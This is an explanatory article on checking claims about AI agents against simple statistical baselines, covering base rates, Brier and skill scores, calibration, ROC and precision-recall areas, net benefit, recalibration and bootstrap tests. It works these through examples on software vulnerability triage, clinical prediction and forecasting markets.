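# Simple statistical baselines as a check on claims about AI agents

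## What a simple baseline is and what it can show

A simple baseline is a fully specified prediction method that takes little effort to run, such as a fixed answer, a short formula or a published risk score. Researchers run it on the same cases as a more elaborate system to find out whether the added complexity improves the predictions, and by how much. Statisticians have made such comparisons for about a century, first with human experts and later with complicated algorithms. The newest systems to compare are AI agents, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out several steps, such as searches or calls to other software, before it answers. Researchers now test agents on judgements where mistakes have serious consequences, such as which software flaw to patch first, which patient will deteriorate and whether a political event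 will happen.

Suppose an agent reads the descriptions of newly published software flaws, looks up what it can about each, and predicts with 96% accuracy whether attackers will exploit it. A rule that always answers "no", without reading anything, can do as well because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. In the test data of *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), 457 of 12,012 flaws appear in KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, so the rule is right for 96.2% of the flaws. It would be more accurate across all published flaws, because Alpay and Alpay over-represented exploited flaws in their sample to make training easier.

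The comparison tests the metric as well as the agent. An agent is more accurate than the rule that always answers "no" only if attackers go on to exploit more than half of the flaws it flags. An agent that flags 1,000 flaws and catches 400 of the 457 exploited flaws has an accuracy of 94.5%, which is lower than the rule's, but any security team would prefer the agent.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, here 3.8%, and a forecaster can use it as a constant forecast by giving every flaw a 3.8% chance of being exploited. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that attackers exploit about 20% of the flaws given a 20% chance. Discrimination is how well a method ranks the cases that have the outcome above those that do not. A forecast can do well on one and badly on the other. The constant 3.8% forecast is perfectly calibrated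 on these data but has no discrimination. A forecaster who gives 90% to every flaw that attackers will exploit and 60% to every other flaw ranks them perfectly but greatly overstates the danger. A team that can patch fifty flaws this week mostly needs a good ranking, while a team deciding whether a flaw justifies taking a hospital's servers offline needs a well-calibrated probability.

### Kinds of baseline, from weak to strong

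A claim that an agent beat "the baseline" means little unless it specifies which baseline. The constant answer is the weakest, and beating it shows only that the agent's positive calls are right more often than wrong. The base rate, used as a probability, is a slightly stronger baseline. An agent that beats it on a score for probabilities has extracted some information from the individual cases, though possibly only information that anyone could see at a glance. Social scientists often report this comparison as $R^2$, which is 0 for predictions no better than the average of past cases, 1 for perfect predictions, and negative for predictions worse than the average. $R^2$ is a skill score, the fraction by which a method reduces the error of a stated baseline.

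A rule that uses only one variable can be surprisingly hard to beat. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines assessments that staff at one hospital recorded for ward patients. Copying each patient's previous assessment gave the right answer 96.19% of the time, and more elaborate methods had no consistent advantage over strong simple baselines. An agent that beat the copying rule would have shown that it can anticipate change, which is presumably what a doctor wants from it. However, a single answer of "no organ dysfunction" fills many cells of the form with zeros, and excluding those cells lowers the rule's accuracy to 94.04%. The test set also had only 539 patients, and the paper explicitly does not conclude that change is unpredictable.

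A logistic regression multiplies each of several variables by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The first version of EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, was a model of this type with 16 features, according to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026). An agent that beats a regression has either found a pattern that a weighted sum cannot express or used information that the regression didn't have, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. A comparison with gradient-boosted trees can help distinguish the two. These models add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so they can pick up thresholds and combinations, such as a fast pulse that matters only when blood pressure is low. If an agent still beats boosted trees trained on past patients' vital signs and laboratory values,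 its advantage more likely comes from doctors' notes or other information missing from that data.

That inference holds only if the trees are properly tuned. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) points to re-evaluations in clinical prediction where missing or badly tuned baselines had exaggerated a new method's contribution. This can happen without bad faith. The statistician David Hand observed in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that a researcher may find a favourite method best simply because they know how to get the best results from it.

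Some baselines are established operational scores that people already rely on, as EPSS has become. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes EPSS as a daily, downloadable estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which uses public exploit code and online mentions as well as the flaw's description. If an agent beats EPSS, defenders have a reason to switch, at least for flaws like those in the test. An agent that loses may still have incremental value, meaning that it adds something to a baseline the decision-maker already has, since two forecasts that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. Much published work cannot show whether an agent beats EPSS or adds to it, because EPSS is a calibrated probability and few studies report calibration rather than discrimination, according to *LLMs for Software Vulnerability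 Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies.

For many questions about world events, the strongest baseline is a crowd forecast or the price on a prediction market. In such a market, a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens trades at roughly the event's probability. The price depends on human judgement, but an evaluator can look it up easily without a language model, and it pools the knowledge of people who lose money when they are wrong. An agent that consistently forecasts better than the price has found something the traders missed. If the agent could see the price and only matches it, it may just have copied it.

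### Human experts and other language models

Papers also use the word "baseline" for comparisons with other language-model systems, which answer different questions. Beating the same model asked once, without tools, shows that the agent's extra steps help, while beating a rival agent shows which of the two is better. Neither comparison shows whether both systems would lose to a baseline that always answers "no". *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, reports that 36% of the papers compared their agent with tools that use no AI, 27% with earlier machine learning, 28% with other agents and 9% with plain language models.

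In the survey, 12% of papers included a comparison with people. Beating people is relevant to whether an agent could take over their task. But it is a weaker result than it sounds if a two-variable formula would also beat them, as it would on many prediction tasks.

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in 1954 in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compares clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the data. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's conclusion, which rests on 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including them are. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

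Some of these rules were very simple. In one study, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new university students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. Meehl called this no significant difference, so the interviews and other extra information gave the counsellors no clear advantage. In another study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each prisoner in 1,000 parole cases. Two prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count when they predicted success (85% and 80% right, against 76%) and much worse when they predicted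 failure (30% and 51%, against 69%), even though they could set doubtful cases aside.

Meehl acknowledged that several of the studies gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were, that some had fitted the equation to the same people whose outcomes it predicted, and that nearly all concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. The later literature is much larger and points the same way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formal rules about 10% more accurate on average. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies (roughly 45 to 64 of them), depending on the analysis. Meehl put the share of studies in which clinicians were more accurate at no more than 5%. In many of the studies, then, clinicians and rules were about equally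 accurate, and the practical case for the formula there is that paying a clerk to apply it costs less than paying a clinician.

### How crude can the formula be?

Meehl's statistical predictions often came from regressions with weights fitted to data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked whether the fitting mattered. He rescaled all variables to a common spread and used common sense to fix only the direction of each (higher test scores should go with higher grades). He then either gave all the variables the same weight or drew the weights at random, ten thousand times per study. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

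| Prediction task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

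In every row, random weights did at least as well as the average human judge, and equal weights did better than the judges. The 0.19 for faculty ratings may be unreliable because it comes from only 23 students. Equal weights also beat the regression in three of the four studies that have both figures. Dawes attributed this to small samples, because a regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The two grade studies had 90 students and 10 variables, while the psychiatric study, where regression clearly did better, had 861 patients and 11 test scores.

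A very simple baseline can beat a more complex one. Loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years were right 74% of the time on average. Regressions on the same kind of task were right about 78% of the time, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time. The usual ranking of baselines by strength is therefore a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who runs only the most complex baseline can miss the best one.

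The Fragile Families Challenge had better data than psychologists had in the 1970s, and its entrants could use modern machine learning. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The best $R^2$ was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

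The baseline was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. The best of the 160 entries were only somewhat better than this, and many were worse. Because that exercise covered only six outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, repeated it with 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. A few outcomes were far more predictable than the rest, but even for those, the winning models typically improved little on a very simple benchmark.

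Simple baselines also perform well against complex methods outside the social sciences, though the results are less extreme. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* used language models to write simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from published studies, and measured how much of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published deep-learning method each baseline closed. The median was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published method. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, which implies that the baselines fell well short on some tasks.

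### Why simple models are hard to beat

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Take two warning signs in a patient, heart rate $X$ and breathing rate $Y$, rescaled to the same spread, and suppose the best possible weighted sum for predicting deterioration is $2X + Y$. A nurse who doesn't know this just adds them. If $r$ is the correlation between the two signs, the nurse's sum and the best sum correlate with each other at

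$$\frac{3\sqrt{1+r}}{\sqrt{2(5+4r)}}$$

which is 0.95 when the signs are unrelated, 0.98 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.99 when $r = 0.8$. What the best sum fails to predict is uncorrelated with both signs, so the nurse's correlation with the actual outcome is the best sum's correlation multiplied by this number. If the best weights achieve 0.50, equal weights achieve 0.47, 0.49 and just under 0.50. When two signs rise and fall together, it hardly matters which one counts double.

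Dawes used a harsher version, in which the forecaster swaps the weights and uses $X + 2Y$. The two sums still correlate at 0.80 when the predictors are unrelated, and at 0.93 when $r = 0.5$. Statisticians call this a flat maximum because accuracy barely changes as the weights move slightly away from the best ones. This requires getting the directions right and using predictors that aren't strongly negatively correlated. At $r = -0.8$, the nurse's sum correlates with the best one at only 0.71.

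Hand showed that adding variables also brings diminishing returns. If every predictor correlates 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other predictor, the first explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33%, four explain 40%, and no number can explain more than 50%, because each new one mostly repeats information in the others. If the predictors were uncorrelated with each other, four would explain all of the variance. Real variables about patients, families or software tend to overlap a good deal, so a short formula captures most of the predictive information. On ten randomly chosen datasets, Hand found that a linear rule from the 1930s achieved at least 85% of the best published result's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

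The small part of an improvement that a simple method misses can still matter. On one of Hand's ten datasets, the linear rule achieved over 90% of the best method's improvement but made about six times as many errors (8.3% against 1.4%). If each error were a missed heart attack, the remaining improvement might justify using the better method. *Comment* (Friedman, 2006), a published reply to Hand, made the more general point that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress.

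The other part of the explanation is noise. Two patients can have identical charts, and one deteriorates while the other goes home. No method that uses only the chart can predict both outcomes correctly. A flexible model will fit accidents of the training data, which makes it less accurate on new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisy outcomes push analysts towards simpler classes of models, that a larger share of the models in those classes performs close to the best, and that some simple model is therefore likely to do about as well as the complicated one the analyst started with. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge fit this account. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the size of an error depended much more on the family being predicted than on the technique. For *The origins of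 unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the underlying study to find out where the unpredictability comes from.

The argument does not apply to outcomes that a complicated function determines without noise, an exception that *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) spells out. One example is whether a long computer program compiles. Chance plays no part in it, and there is no reason to expect a weighted sum of a few features to predict it as well as a system that can read the code.

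### Fixed inputs, repeated outcomes

None of the classic studies tested a language model, and two features of them limit how far their results apply to agents. The first is that the inputs were mostly fixed. Dawes claimed that, in the literature, clinical judgement had never proved superior to statistical prediction when both used "the same codable input variables". An agent can look for more information. Dawes thought the value of human experts lay in knowing what to look for, and cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features that the same doctors had coded from the biopsies did, once a regression combined them. By analogy, an agent's advantage over a formula seems more likely to come from finding and coding evidence than from weighing it. Extra material does not guarantee an advantage,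 though, and the counsellors' interviews and eight-page forms did not give them one.

The second is that the outcomes recur. There are thousands of past cases of students, parolees and patients from which to compute a base rate or fit a regression. The base rate for whether a particular ceasefire will hold until March, by contrast, depends on which earlier ceasefires one counts as similar, and sensible people can pick very different sets. For a question like that, a crowd forecast or a market price may be the only strong baseline available.

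## How to score an agent against a baseline

Suppose a security team faces 1,000 newly published flaws, and attackers will exploit 40 of them within a month. An agent gives 80 of the flaws a 90% chance of exploitation, and attackers exploit 32 of these. It gives the other 920 a 1% chance, and attackers exploit 8. The simple baseline gives every flaw the base rate, a 4% chance. The agent scores worse than the baseline on the Brier score, the most widely used score for probabilities, although many security teams would be right to prefer the agent.

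### Brier score and skill score

That score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for case $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's original version gives figures twice as large, and some forecasting leaderboards publish a rescaled version called the Brier Index.)

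The agent's 48 false alarms each have a squared error of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for a total of 38.9. Its eight misses add 7.8, and everything else adds 0.4. Dividing the sum by 1,000 gives a score of 0.047. Always predicting the base rate gives $0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.038$, which is better.

The square makes honesty the best policy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for forecasting agents, give a short proof. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

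$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Trading profit is not proper, because it also depends on the size and timing of the bets.

The skill score compares the method's error with the baseline's:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS_{\text{method}}}{BS_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The agent's skill is $1 - 0.0471/0.0384 = -0.23$, so its error is 23% larger than the baseline's. A Brier score means little without a baseline for comparison. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version of EPSS, reports a Brier score of 0.0162 and calls it "objectively very low". Attackers were active against almost 8,000 of roughly 190,000 flaws in the test month, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.04. The model's skill is therefore about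 0.6, which is good. But if attackers had been active against only 1.65% of the flaws, always forecasting that rate would also have scored 0.0162, and a model with that score would have had no skill.

Strictly, the baseline should use a base rate known in advance, since nobody knows this month's rate until the month is over. The choice of rate usually makes little difference. Using last year's rate of 6% instead of this month's 4% would add only $(0.06-0.04)^2 = 0.0004$ to the baseline's score.

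### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, a forecast of $p_k$ and an observed frequency of $o_k$, and the overall base rate is $\bar{o}$. Then

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

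Reliability measures poor calibration, so despite its name, lower is better. The agent's is 0.0200, nearly all of it from cases where it forecast 90% but the event happened 40% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones, so higher is better, and the agent's is 0.0113. Uncertainty is 0.0384. It depends only on the cases and equals the score from always forecasting the base rate.

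*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to interpret the first two parts. If the agent's 0.9 is replaced with the observed 0.40, and its 0.01 with the observed 0.0087 (8 in 920), the ranking stays the same, but the Brier score falls to 0.027 and the skill rises to +0.29. Reliability is the difference between the original score and this recalibrated score, and resolution is the difference between the recalibrated score and the base rate's. The agent had enough information to remove 29% of the baseline's error, but it added more error than that by overstating the danger.

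Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on forecast verification that statistical correction can fix reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. An agent with good resolution but poor reliability therefore needs a conversion table, while a manager should give an agent with poor resolution better evidence or replace it.

Negative skill can also result from a scoring error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five language models from 2025 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their yes-or-no answers were right 64% to 69% of the time, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had positive skill (0.06), and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had −0.80. Nel attributes the poor skill scores to overconfidence. The published forecasts suggest another cause as well. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% on 299 of the 300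 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so if its answers had matched those probabilities, about 40% of them would have been right, rather than 65%. It must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in "no", which the scoring counted as a high probability of "yes".

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found positive skill in four Claude models, including two newer ones. The models answered about 1,500 questions from another market, Polymarket, without searching. They scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate, which is a skill of 11% to 15%.

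### Scores for the ranking alone

The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of exploited flaws that a method flags against the share of harmless flaws that it flags, for every possible cut-off. The area has a simple meaning. Pick one exploited and one harmless flaw at random, and it is the chance that the method ranks the exploited one higher, with ties counting half. The agent puts 80% of the exploited flaws and 5% of the harmless ones in its top group, so its area is

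$$0.8 \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95) = 0.875$$

The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. A baseline that predicts the base rate for every case ties every pair, so it scores 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even though the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk.

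The precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit (precision) against the share of exploited flaws that the method flags (recall). Average precision, a common estimate of the area under this curve, is $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.33$ for the agent, compared with 0.04 for a random order.

Specialists disagree about which area to use when outcomes are rare. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* uses precision and recall on the grounds that ROC curves may mislead. Van Calster and colleagues consider that criticism unfounded, and object that the precision-recall area depends on how common the outcome is. If we remove 600 harmless flaws from the example at random, so that attackers exploit 40 of 400, the agent raises 18 false alarms instead of 48. Its average precision rises to 0.53, though the agent hasn't changed, and its ROC area is still 0.875.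 A test set with extra exploited flaws, like the one Alpay and Alpay used, therefore inflates a method's precision. However, the ROC area doesn't show that 60% of the agent's alarms are false on the original 1,000 flaws. A patching team gets little benefit when a method correctly ignores one more harmless flaw, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that such cases may be irrelevant outside medicine. For patching, precision at the real base rate is the more useful figure.

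### A fixed budget and a decision threshold

Both areas average over cut-offs that a team would never use. A team that can patch 80 flaws this month needs to know what those 80 patches achieve. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* calls recall "coverage" and precision "efficiency", because security staff find the technical terms unintuitive. With 80 patches, the agent's coverage is 80% (32 of 40) and its efficiency is 40% (32 of 80). Choosing 80 patches at random would give 8% coverage and 4% efficiency on average.

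Both methods need the same budget, since anyone can reach 100% coverage by patching everything. The budget also has to be realistic. With only 50 patches, the team would have to choose arbitrarily among the 80 flaws the agent rated equally, and would catch about 20 exploited ones. With 200, it would catch about 33, hardly more than with 80, because the agent's ranking doesn't distinguish among the remaining 920. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* notes that studies of prioritisation already tend to count how many exploited or high-priority flaws appear near the top of the queue.

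Other teams have no fixed budget and act whenever the risk is high enough. Net benefit scores those decisions. If a team patches every flaw with a probability of at least $t$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $TP$ counts the exploited flaws it patches and $FP$ the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.2 means that the team will accept four needless patches for each useful one, so each needless patch counts a quarter as much. The agent's net benefit is $0.032 - 0.048/4 = 0.020$, which is as good as patching 20 exploited flaws and no harmless ones. Patching nothing scores 0, and so does the base-rate forecast, because 4% is below the threshold. Patching everything scores −0.20.

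*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two checks. A method beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among flagged cases is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among unflagged cases is below it. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent passes both checks, with event rates of 40% among flagged cases and 0.9% among unflagged ones. At 0.5 it fails the first, and its net benefit is −0.016. A team that patched only flaws with at least an even chance of exploitation would do better to patch nothing than to follow the agent, because the agent assigns a 90% probability to flaws whose real risk is 40%. The recalibrated agent flags nothing at that threshold, so its net benefit is 0.

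The agent can lose on the Brier score and still be useful, because the score averages over every possible threshold. If each needless patch carries a penalty of $2t$ and each missed exploit a penalty of $2(1-t)$, we can average the penalties over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. The result is $\int_0^p 2t\,dt = p^2$ for a harmless flaw with forecast $p$ and $\int_p^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2$ for an exploited one, which are the Brier penalties. The average includes thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, where the agent does worse than patching nothing, but those don't matter to a team that works at 0.2. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares several ways of plotting performance across thresholds, which let readers look up their own.

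A model can have a high ROC area but add little net benefit over a simple baseline. Van Calster and colleagues test ADNEX, a formula that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its ROC area is 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flags 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443. The baseline of giving all the women advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.428. The gain of 0.014 is worth having, since it equals about 13 fewer needless advanced operations per 100 women with no loss in detection, but it can't be calculated from the ROC area alone.

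### Accuracy and calibration error when outcomes are rare

With a cut-off of 50%, the agent is 94.4% accurate, while always answering "no" is 96.0% accurate. The difference, −1.6 percentage points, equals the agent's net benefit at a threshold of 0.5, because both measures treat a needless patch and a missed attack as equally bad. Recalibration raises the agent's accuracy to 96.0%, but only because its probabilities then all fall below 50%, so it flags no flaws.

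The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has a similar problem. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures by two criteria: whether predicting the true probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors or weighs them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both. When they recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper score improved, while accuracy and F1 got worse.

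Expected calibration error (ECE) looks like the natural remedy. It groups forecasts into bins and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|p_k - o_k|$$

The agent's ECE is $0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.92 \times 0.0013 = 0.041$, or about four percentage points. This average is low only because 920 easy cases dilute the error. For the 80 flaws that the team will act on, the forecasts are wrong by 50 points. A forecaster who gave every flaw a zero probability of exploitation would get 0.040, slightly better than the agent. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes the same dilution in medical data and proposes a reweighted version of ECE.

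*JUCAL* (2026) points out that always predicting the base rate gives a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) adds that ECE can change a great deal with the choice of bins.

ECE also depends on the size of the test. If ten flaws each have a true 4% risk, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so even a perfect forecaster appears to be at least four points off. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that, for a model whose calibration stays fixed, ECE falls as the number of cases grows. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), the distortion is worse for better-calibrated models. An agent tested on 300 cases and a baseline tested on 30,000 can't be compared on ECE. A calibration plot, which shows the stated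 and observed rates group by group, is safer. The agent's plot would clearly show the point at 90% stated and 40% observed.

### Recalibration

In practice, evaluators recalibrate with one of two standard methods. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with a single input, the log-odds of the stated probability:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ell)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a = -1.806$ and $b = 0.638$, this turns the agent's 0.9 into 0.40 and its 0.01 into 0.0087. A slope $b$ below 1 pulls extreme forecasts inwards, which is the usual correction for overconfidence. The ranking of the forecasts stays the same as long as $b$ is positive.

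Isotonic regression assumes only that the real probability never falls as the forecast rises. It sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. If attackers exploit 30% of the flaws rated 0.6 but only 20% of an equal number rated 0.7, both groups get 25%. The method can correct any distortion that keeps the order, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers and is therefore the safer choice with 40 exploited flaws.

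| Measure | Base rate | Agent | Agent, recalibrated | What it tells a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.027 | Average error of the probabilities |
| Skill score | 0 | −0.23 | +0.29 | Share of the baseline's error removed |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | How well it ranks flaws |
| Average precision | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.33 | How pure the top of the queue is |
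| Coverage, 80 patches | 8% | 80% | 80% | Share of attacks prevented |
| Efficiency, 80 patches | 4% | 40% | 40% | Share of patches that were needed |
| Net benefit at 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | Value if four needless patches per useful one are acceptable |
| Net benefit at 0.5 | 0 | −0.016 | 0 | Value if only one is acceptable |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 96.0% | Very little |
| ECE | 0 | 0.041 | 0 | Very little without a plot |

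The recalibrated column is slightly too favourable, because 0.40 and 0.0087 come from the same outcomes they are used to predict. With two groups the effect is tiny. But if the agent had given every flaw a slightly different probability, replacing each probability with its observed frequency would turn each forecast into the outcome itself, giving a perfect but meaningless Brier score of zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that Murphy's split has this bias whenever analysts compute it from a finite sample, so it overstates how well the forecasts could do after recalibration.

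The remedy is to fit the recalibration on one set of cases and score it on another, preferably a later one. Recalibration can help even if the first set is not perfectly representative. If attackers happened to exploit 20 of 40 flagged flaws there, the team would replace 0.9 with 0.50 instead of 0.40, and the skill on new cases would still be about 0.27. Related cases should stay on the same side of the split. Huang (2026) held out whole groups of tasks when recalibrating automatic graders of agents' work in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* One grader, GPT-4o-mini, had overestimated the agents' success by 7.9 percentage points compared with expert graders. After recalibration, its average matched the experts'.

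The baseline should be calibrated too. Analysts often train decision trees on rare outcomes after rebalancing the data, by discarding common cases or inventing rare ones, and the trees then overestimate the risk. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that rebalancing raised ECE on all five datasets it tested. In the worst case, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395, mostly because discarding common cases had left only about 50 cases to train on. For trees trained with invented rare cases, isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE of any method tested, on every dataset. If an agent gets a better Brier score than uncorrected trees, the reason may be only that rebalancing distorted the trees' probabilities.

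The opposite comparison is also unfair, because a regression learns the base rate (attackers exploit only 4% of flaws) from thousands of past cases, while an agent asked about one flaw at a time may not have that information. Recalibrating both shows which predictions are more informative. The raw scores still matter to a team without past outcomes to recalibrate on, so a good evaluation reports both raw and recalibrated scores.

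### Is the difference larger than chance?

The agent and the baseline forecast the same flaws, so an evaluator should subtract their errors flaw by flaw and average the differences. Some cases are hard for every method, and subtraction removes much of that shared noise, which can make a small difference detectable. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval of 0.173 to 0.193, and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192, with an interval of 0.181 to 0.203. Although these intervals overlap, the newer model was worse by 0.009 when the two were compared question by question, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

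Li and colleagues computed these intervals with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the difference, repeats both steps thousands of times (10,000 in their study), and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

On the 1,000 flaws, the recalibrated agent beats the base rate by 0.011, with an interval of about 0.005 to 0.018 from a standard approximation to the bootstrap. This assumes the recalibration came from other data. The raw agent does worse than the base rate by 0.009, but its interval runs from 0.024 worse to 0.006 better, so its skill of −0.23 is compatible with no real difference.

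The precision of a test on 1,000 flaws depends mostly on the 40 that were exploited. The 32 of these that the agent flagged produce almost 90% of the variance in the recalibrated comparison. The agent's coverage of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 90%, and adding 10,000 unexploited flaws would not narrow it. Suppose a baseline, also with 80 patches, catches 28 of the 40. If both methods catch 26 of the same flaws, the agent alone catches six and the baseline alone catches two. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. With 400 exploited flaws and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance. An evaluator planning a test should therefore first estimate how many positive cases, here exploited flaws, it will contain.

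When outcomes are closer to even, the number of questions is the main limit. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that the paired difference between an agent's forecast $p$ and a market price $b$ has a variance of $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$ on a question with true probability $q$. If the agent typically departs from the price by 15 percentage points on questions near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. An advantage of 0.02 is large, since an agent that was exactly right every time the market was off by 15 points would have an advantage of 0.0225. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election provide closer to one question's worth of information than ten, so a bootstrap should draw them together.

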